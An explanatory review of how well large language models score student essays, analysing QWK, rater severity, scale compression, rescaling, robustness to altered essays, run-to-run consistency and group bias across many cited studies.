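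The gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan has a different cause, which is that the model made larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan. Marks there were more spread out, which should have raised QWK. With errors the size of those at Cambridge, the model would have reached about 0.68, but its typical error was 1.5 times as large and it reached 0.28. Corsi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion for the average of the three models they tested. They attributed only 12% of the difference in average error between the two universities to the mix of grades, and the rest to less accurate marking of assignments within the same grade band.

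Noisier human marks at Manchester Metropolitan could explain part of the gap in correlation, but are unlikely to explain all of it. To do so, those marks would need a reliability of about 0.3 or less, even if the Cambridge marks contained no error. That is below the lowest published correlation between markers that Corsi and colleagues use as a benchmark. Corsi and colleagues could not tell whether the assignments, the marking conventions or the students' writing made the difference.

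The three values are easier to interpret if the table is used to compare GPT-5.4 with a program that gave every assignment its university's average mark. That program's typical error would have equalled the standard deviation of the marks. GPT-5.4's typical error was clearly smaller than that at Cambridge, barely smaller at Manchester Metropolitan and larger at Nottingham.

Scale length does not explain GPT-5.4's low QWK values, since long scales tend to raise QWK and the universities allowed 17 or 32 marks. TOEFL11's three-level scale probably lowered text-davinci-003's QWK of 0.39. The later result of about 0.6 also came from TOEFL11, so the improvement since 2023 is probably real, though Yoshida's prompts differed from Mizumoto and Eguchi's.

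Many rankings of individual models are unreliable because the samples are small. Rangel and Davalos ran four Claude models on only the first 50 essays of their sample and compared them with the open-weight models on the same essays. At that size, the typical interval was 0.18 either side of the estimate. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.30 and the larger one 0.26, the reverse of their order on the full 1,000 essays.

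Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest QWK on the 50 essays, 0.75, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.85. The sample is too small to show that it scores essays better than the best open-weight model, which reached 0.61, but Claude's interval does not overlap those of the gpt-oss models. The strongest commercial models may therefore be much better at scoring essays than the open ones, and the weak gpt-oss results are a poor basis for predicting GPT-6's performance.

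Li and colleagues found QWK values from near 0 to near 0.97, a range too wide for small samples alone to explain. If a model's true QWK is 0.60, about 95% of samples of 50 essays will give a value between 0.39 and 0.75. The studies at the two ends of the range must also differ in some other way, such as in the essays, the raters, the prompt or the model.

The best-supported finding is that trained models agree with human scorers more closely than prompted models do. ASAP 2.0, the Arabic study and the work of Kim and colleagues each tested both on the same kind of essays, so differences in the human scores or the scale cannot explain much of the gap. The gaps are also too large to be sampling error. With 307 test answers, the confidence interval in the Arabic study would be about 0.60 to 0.73 for the prompted model's 0.67 and about 0.85 to 0.90 for the trained model's 0.88.

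The advantage does not necessarily carry over to new tasks, because a model trained on one set of raters and questions learns patterns specific to them. Rangel and Davalos tested this by fitting their combination of word count and model scores on six of the seven ASAP 2.0 prompts and applying it to the seventh, holding out each prompt in turn. It averaged 0.74 and reached at least 0.70 on five of the seven. On the prompt about car-free cities, which had the longest essays, it reached only 0.63, while the best open-weight model reached 0.70 without any scored essays.

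## What a given value says about a language model's scoring

A language model with a low QWK may be unable to tell good essays from weak ones, or it may rank them well but use the scale differently from the human raters. A mismatch of scale is much easier to correct than a poor ranking.

### Ranking, mean and spread

The concordance form of QWK separates these two faults. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the human scores, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the two means, measured in human standard deviations. Then

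$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2u}{1 + u^2 + \delta^2}$$

The correlation $r$ reflects how well the model orders the essays, and the fraction, or scale factor, is the penalty for a different mean or spread. These are the results for a model whose scores correlate at 0.70 with the human scores:

| Model's scores | Scale factor | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and spread as the human scores | 1.00 | 0.70 |
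| Half a standard deviation too low | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| A full standard deviation too low | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Right mean, half the spread | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Half a standard deviation too low, half the spread | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The model orders the essays equally well in every row. A QWK of 0.47 could also come from a model with the right mean and spread but a correlation of only 0.47. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if a study also reports the correlation, or the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores.

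### Harsh models and generous ones

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska report those figures in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They tested five open-weight models on ASAP 2.0, where each essay has one overall score, and on two collections by English learners with a score for each trait, ELLIPSE and DREsS. One prompt gave the model only the names of the traits and the scale. The other added the full rubric. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0. Dividing each reported QWK by its scale factor gives the correlation it implies:

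| Score | Prompt | Mean gap, in points | QWK | Scale factor | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | Names only | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall | Full rubric | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | Names only | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | Full rubric | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | Names only | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
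| DREsS, content | Names only | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The full rubric raised QWK on ASAP 2.0 and lowered it for cohesion, but the implied correlation hardly changed in either case, so the prompt changed how harshly the model scored and had little effect on how well it ordered the essays. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another and make the model score too strictly, which fits the cohesion result.

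The implied correlations are approximate. The published figures average over two parts of each dataset, and the names-only scores for ASAP 2.0 must have included some fractions. (With whole numbers, the reported exact agreement of 17% would mean an average error of at least 0.83 points, but the reported error is 0.73.)

Grammar has by far the lowest QWK in the table, yet the model ordered essays by grammar only somewhat worse than by cohesion. Its QWK is low mostly because the model scored grammar a full point too low on average, on a five-point scale. Adding 1.04 points to every grammar score would raise QWK to about 0.49, before any rounding. Correcting the mean in the same way would barely change QWK for content on DREsS, where the mean was nearly right and the ordering was poor.

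The harshness on grammar, spelling and similar traits was consistent enough to detect in small samples. For most combinations of model, prompt and trait on ELLIPSE, a bootstrap interval around the average error excluded zero with only five essays. Kucia and colleagues note that their prompts left out the writers' ages and language backgrounds. Human raters adjust their expectations to such facts, and a model without them may judge learners against an ideal native speaker.

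Other models err in the opposite direction. Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, collected ratings from 37 teachers on 20 stories by German pupils aged about 13, and had five language models rate each story ten times from 1 to 6. They reported rank correlations instead of QWK. The last column estimates QWK by using the rank correlation as $r$:

| Rater | Mean | Standard deviation | Rank correlation with teachers | Estimated QWK |
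|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.65 | 0.86 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.85 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.34 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| o1-preview | 4.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.55 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o ordered the stories better than GPT-3.5, but its estimated QWK was no better because it scored too generously. Llama 3's mean score was closest to the teachers' mean, yet it could barely order the stories, so a matching mean is no evidence of good scoring. The correlations are rough because there were only 20 stories, and the interval around GPT-4o's correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

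Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel out in the overall mean. OpenAI's o1-preview gave plot logic an average of 5.19, against the teachers' 3.93, but gave spelling 2.91, against their 3.43, so adding the same constant to every score would not correct both. The spelling difference was not statistically significant.

An earlier test shows both faults in one model. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had GPT-3.5 score the essays for ASAP prompt 1. Its mean score was 1.90, while the human raters' was about 4.3. Even if it had ranked the essays perfectly, that gap would have limited its QWK to 0.14. Its correlation with the first rater was 0.23, which puts its QWK at about 0.03. Llama 2, with a mean of 3.62 and a correlation of 0.59, would have reached about 0.42. GPT-3.5 was much too harsh on American essays but slightly generous to German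 ones, so severity depends on the combination of model, prompt and task.

Sunkavalli measured how much severity varies between models. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. QWK, averaged over the exam's five criteria, ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. From version 4.5 to 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the average score dropped by 133 points and QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. A reader who saw only QWK would conclude that the newer version was worse at judging essays.

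These shifts were large, but the correlations were also modest for all twelve models, so correcting the scale perfectly would still leave the models well short of 0.70. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the human scores, since each essay had only one recorded score.

### Scores that cluster in the middle

Language models often use too little of the scale. On ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos found that 97% of the scores from 18 open-weight models were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that the raters scored 1.

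The narrow spread of the models' scores is a serious problem for the best and weakest writers, but it explains little of the low QWK. A spread 0.62 times that of the human scores gives a scale factor of 0.90. The median model's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.53, and 0.53 × 0.90 is 0.47, close to the median QWK of 0.48. If the median model's scores had the same mean and spread as the human scores, its QWK would still be only about 0.53.

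Some clustering of scores also keeps errors small, as it does for least-squares models. Stretching the median model's scores to the full spread of the human scores would raise QWK from 0.47 to 0.53 but increase the squared error by almost 30%.

Rater error also makes the averages at the two ends of the scale exaggerate the problem. Essays that one rater scored 6 include some that the rater overrated, so even a perfect scorer would give the whole group an average below 6. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wetzler and colleagues in which machines marked weak psychology essays leniently and strong ones harshly, a pattern that rater error can also create.

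Sunkavalli allowed for this by sorting ASAP essays by the first rater's score and then comparing the models with the second rater, whose errors are separate from the first rater's. All eleven models still compressed the scale on prompts 1 and 7. There was no compression on prompt 2, and the typical model exaggerated the differences between essays on prompt 8. A developer therefore has to check each test for compression.

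### Rescaling on a few scored essays

A team can correct the scale without retraining the model. Human raters score a small sample of essays, and the team compares their scores with the model's and applies the resulting adjustment to the other essays. The simplest adjustment adds a constant to the model's scores. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks them until their spread matches that of the human scores. A more flexible method matches percentiles. If human raters give a 5 or 6 to the top 7% of essays, the model's top 7% also get a 5 or 6.

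*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that uses the percentile method as its last step. A regression first combines the model's trait scores into one number, which the system then maps onto the distribution of human scores in a small sample. The regression can change the order of the essays, while the mapping can only create or remove ties.

Correcting a constant error does not take many scored essays. One model in the first table scores a full standard deviation too harshly. An offset estimated from 30 scored essays would typically be off by 0.14 standard deviations, and applying it would raise the model's QWK from 0.47 to about 0.69, close to the 0.70 that its ordering of the essays allows.

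Real models gain less from correction, because their errors are not constant. Without correction, the typical error of Sunkavalli's twelve models on the ENEM essays was 191 points. An offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating on 100 essays reduced it to 154. Percentile matching reduced it only to 178, because it fit chance variation in the small sample.

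Rangel and Davalos had even less success with a single model. They used 100 scored essays to learn new cut-points between the score levels for the best open-weight model, and QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538. The model gave only whole-number scores from 1 to 6, so the new cut-points had to move all essays with the same score together. The new scores included more 1s, 5s and 6s, but the share that differed from the human score by two points or more rose from 7% to 20%.

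Their paper nevertheless concludes that calibration, not model capacity, limits prompted models, and its title describes the models as "close in order". Its results suggest otherwise, because the method reached the level of human raters when essay length was added to the models' scores, which changes the order of the essays. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. The models mainly lacked information that the raters used, or a habit that the raters had.

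Whether adding length improves the scoring depends on why human raters gave longer essays higher scores. Good writers tend to write more in the time allowed, so length carries some information about writing quality. If raters also reward length for its own sake, the higher QWK comes partly from copying their bias. Kucia and colleagues found the same gap on ASAP 2.0, where the correlation with word count was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for Llama's. On ELLIPSE they found the reverse, with 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for Llama's. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in consequential decisions and suggest that models less sensitive to it may be closer to the rubric.

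Rescaling that keeps the essays in the same order improves the scores students receive, but it does not improve the model's reading of the essays or help a school pick the ten weakest writers for extra help. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the ENEM essays and examined Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. Before any correction, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the model's. An offset from 100 scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed by the model's score when they should have failed by the human one, so the model still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

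Comparisons between prompted and trained models should account for the trained model having already learned how the scoring scale is used. Rescaling the prompted model's scores using a small sample, or comparing correlations, would show how much of the trained model's lead comes from ordering the essays better.

The correction also has to be redone when the scoring format or the model changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, switching from separate criteria to one overall score changed some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores on the same essays. For four of the five model version changes in the study, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

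### Altered essays

Even a high QWK describes only scores on ordinary essays, from one set of runs, averaged over all students. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five systems built on ASAP, from a feature-based program to one that used BERT, on altered essays. They changed up to a quarter of each essay by inserting song lyrics, false statements or unrelated lines from Wikipedia, deleting passages, or breaking the grammar.

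Two hundred people also scored original and altered versions, and they gave the altered ones about 3 to 4 points less on a 10-point scale. The systems took off no more than 2 points, and for some alterations they added a point. Adding unrelated material raised the systems' scores on average. In genuine essays, length and varied vocabulary tend to accompany good writing, so a system that relies on them can agree well with human raters without checking whether the text makes sense.

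Few students put song lyrics in an essay for a human reader, so the test does not show that the systems' ordinary scores were wrong. But students who know that a program will score their work have more reason to pad it, and a QWK calculated on essays written for human readers cannot predict how the program will score padded essays.

Newer systems resist some of these tricks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their own company's system, in which GPT-5-series models pick out features of a response and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Students had described how they would handle workplace and classroom situations. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses and scored them again:

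| Alteration | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole response repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 66 | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters changed at random | | 2.98 |

Repeating the response lowered the score, whereas an earlier system that Walsh and Ivan cite had added almost a point on a 1–6 scale for repetition. Off-topic responses lost many points. But these were short answers, and spelling and style deliberately did not count. In a writing test, it would be a flaw if garbling 30% of the characters barely changed a system's score.

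A short-answer study, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), found the opposite weakness. Typing errors and irrelevant words lowered a model's agreement with human graders, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. Some synonyms changed the answer's meaning, so part of that drop may reflect correct grading. Testing current models on full-length essays, and having people score the altered versions too, would show whether the 2020 findings still apply.

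### Repeated runs

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same essay different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this variation and can raise QWK. Suppose two runs of a model correlate at 0.75, and the average of three runs has a QWK of 0.70. A single run with the same mean and spread as that average would have a QWK of about 0.64. The lower figure applies when the model scores a student's essay only once.

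Seßler and colleagues ran each model ten times and used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent its scores were. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.80 for o1-preview and 0.73 for GPT-4o, but about zero for Llama 3 and Mixtral. Although GPT-3.5 was the most consistent, it agreed with the teachers less than o1-preview or GPT-4o did.

A model's scores can also correlate strongly with human scores while many individual scores change from run to run. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded the exams of 435 students four times, with totals out of 40. Its correlation with the human graders was between 0.962 and 0.966 every time, yet only 49% of students received the same total in all four runs. Changes of a point or so hardly affect a correlation or a QWK because they are much smaller than the differences between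 students, but they can change the grade of a student near a boundary.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The averaged scores of its most consistent model, from DeepSeek, had an intraclass correlation of 0.992, but two runs gave a response the same score only 72% of the time.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time, such as the version of GPT-4o, the wording of the prompt or the amount of randomness, and the new scores were within one point of the old ones at least 81% of the time, and usually more than 90%. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, though, when scores bunch together on a 10-point scale. Sunkavalli found that much of the variation between runs came from the randomness setting, and that turning it down left the models' severity almost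 unchanged, so a model can give the same scores on every run and still be 189 points too harsh.

### Groups of students

QWK is especially insensitive to errors that affect only a small group of students. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.70 and the right mean and spread has a QWK of 0.70. If it instead scored one tenth of the students half a standard deviation too low, although their essays were as good as everyone else's, its overall QWK would drop only to 0.69, while its QWK among those students would be 0.62.

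The average signed difference between the model's and the human scores, calculated for each group, shows directly whether the model scores that group higher or lower than human raters do. Calculating QWK for each group is not a reliable check for this, because QWK also depends on how widely the group's scores vary.

Research on language models has found such differences, though not everywhere. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could guess writers' gender and first language from their essays. When the model gave a definite answer, it was right 86–96% of the time about gender and 75–87% about first language. Its scores also showed a bias related to language background, and on some sets of essays its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it had identified them correctly. This does not prove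 that the model marked them down for being non-native, because the essays that are easiest to identify probably contain the most learner errors, and the model may penalize those errors more than human raters do.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing below the human reference. The bias was most severe on essays and weaker on mathematics and programming answers, which the model could check for correctness.

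*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found less to worry about. Most of the models it tested made errors of similar size for Asian and non-Asian writers and for older and younger ones. On two types of writing, commentaries and suggestions, the gap in error rates reached 5%. The studies looked at different groups, so their results do not conflict. All of them treat human scores as the standard, so a model that shares the raters' prejudice against a group would look fair.

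### What a study needs to report

Most of what a reader needs comes from scores that the researchers already have:

- the mean and standard deviation of the model's and the human scores, and the correlation between them
- the QWK between two human raters on the same essays, or PRMSE if enough essays have two scores
- a confidence interval, and separate results for each prompt or trait
- the QWK of a simple rule based on essay length, with cut-points learned from a separate sample
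- the number of essays for which the model gave no usable score.

Rangel and Davalos recommend several of these, including the length rule, which shows whether a model scores essays better than a word count does. The number of unusable scores matters because leaving out those essays changes the sample. Their best open-weight model gave no valid score for about 2% of essays.

Researchers should also state whether each score came from one run or an average of several and, if from one run, how often a second run agreed. If they rescaled the scores, they should give QWK before and after, measured on essays not used for the rescaling. They should report the average error for each identifiable group of students and, if students will know that a program is scoring their essays, test a sample of padded or off-topic essays.

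The report should also give the exact model version, the prompt and the date. Claude Sonnet's QWK on the ENEM essays changed by 0.11 in one update, more than the 0.10 that the Williamson rules allow between a machine and a human rater.
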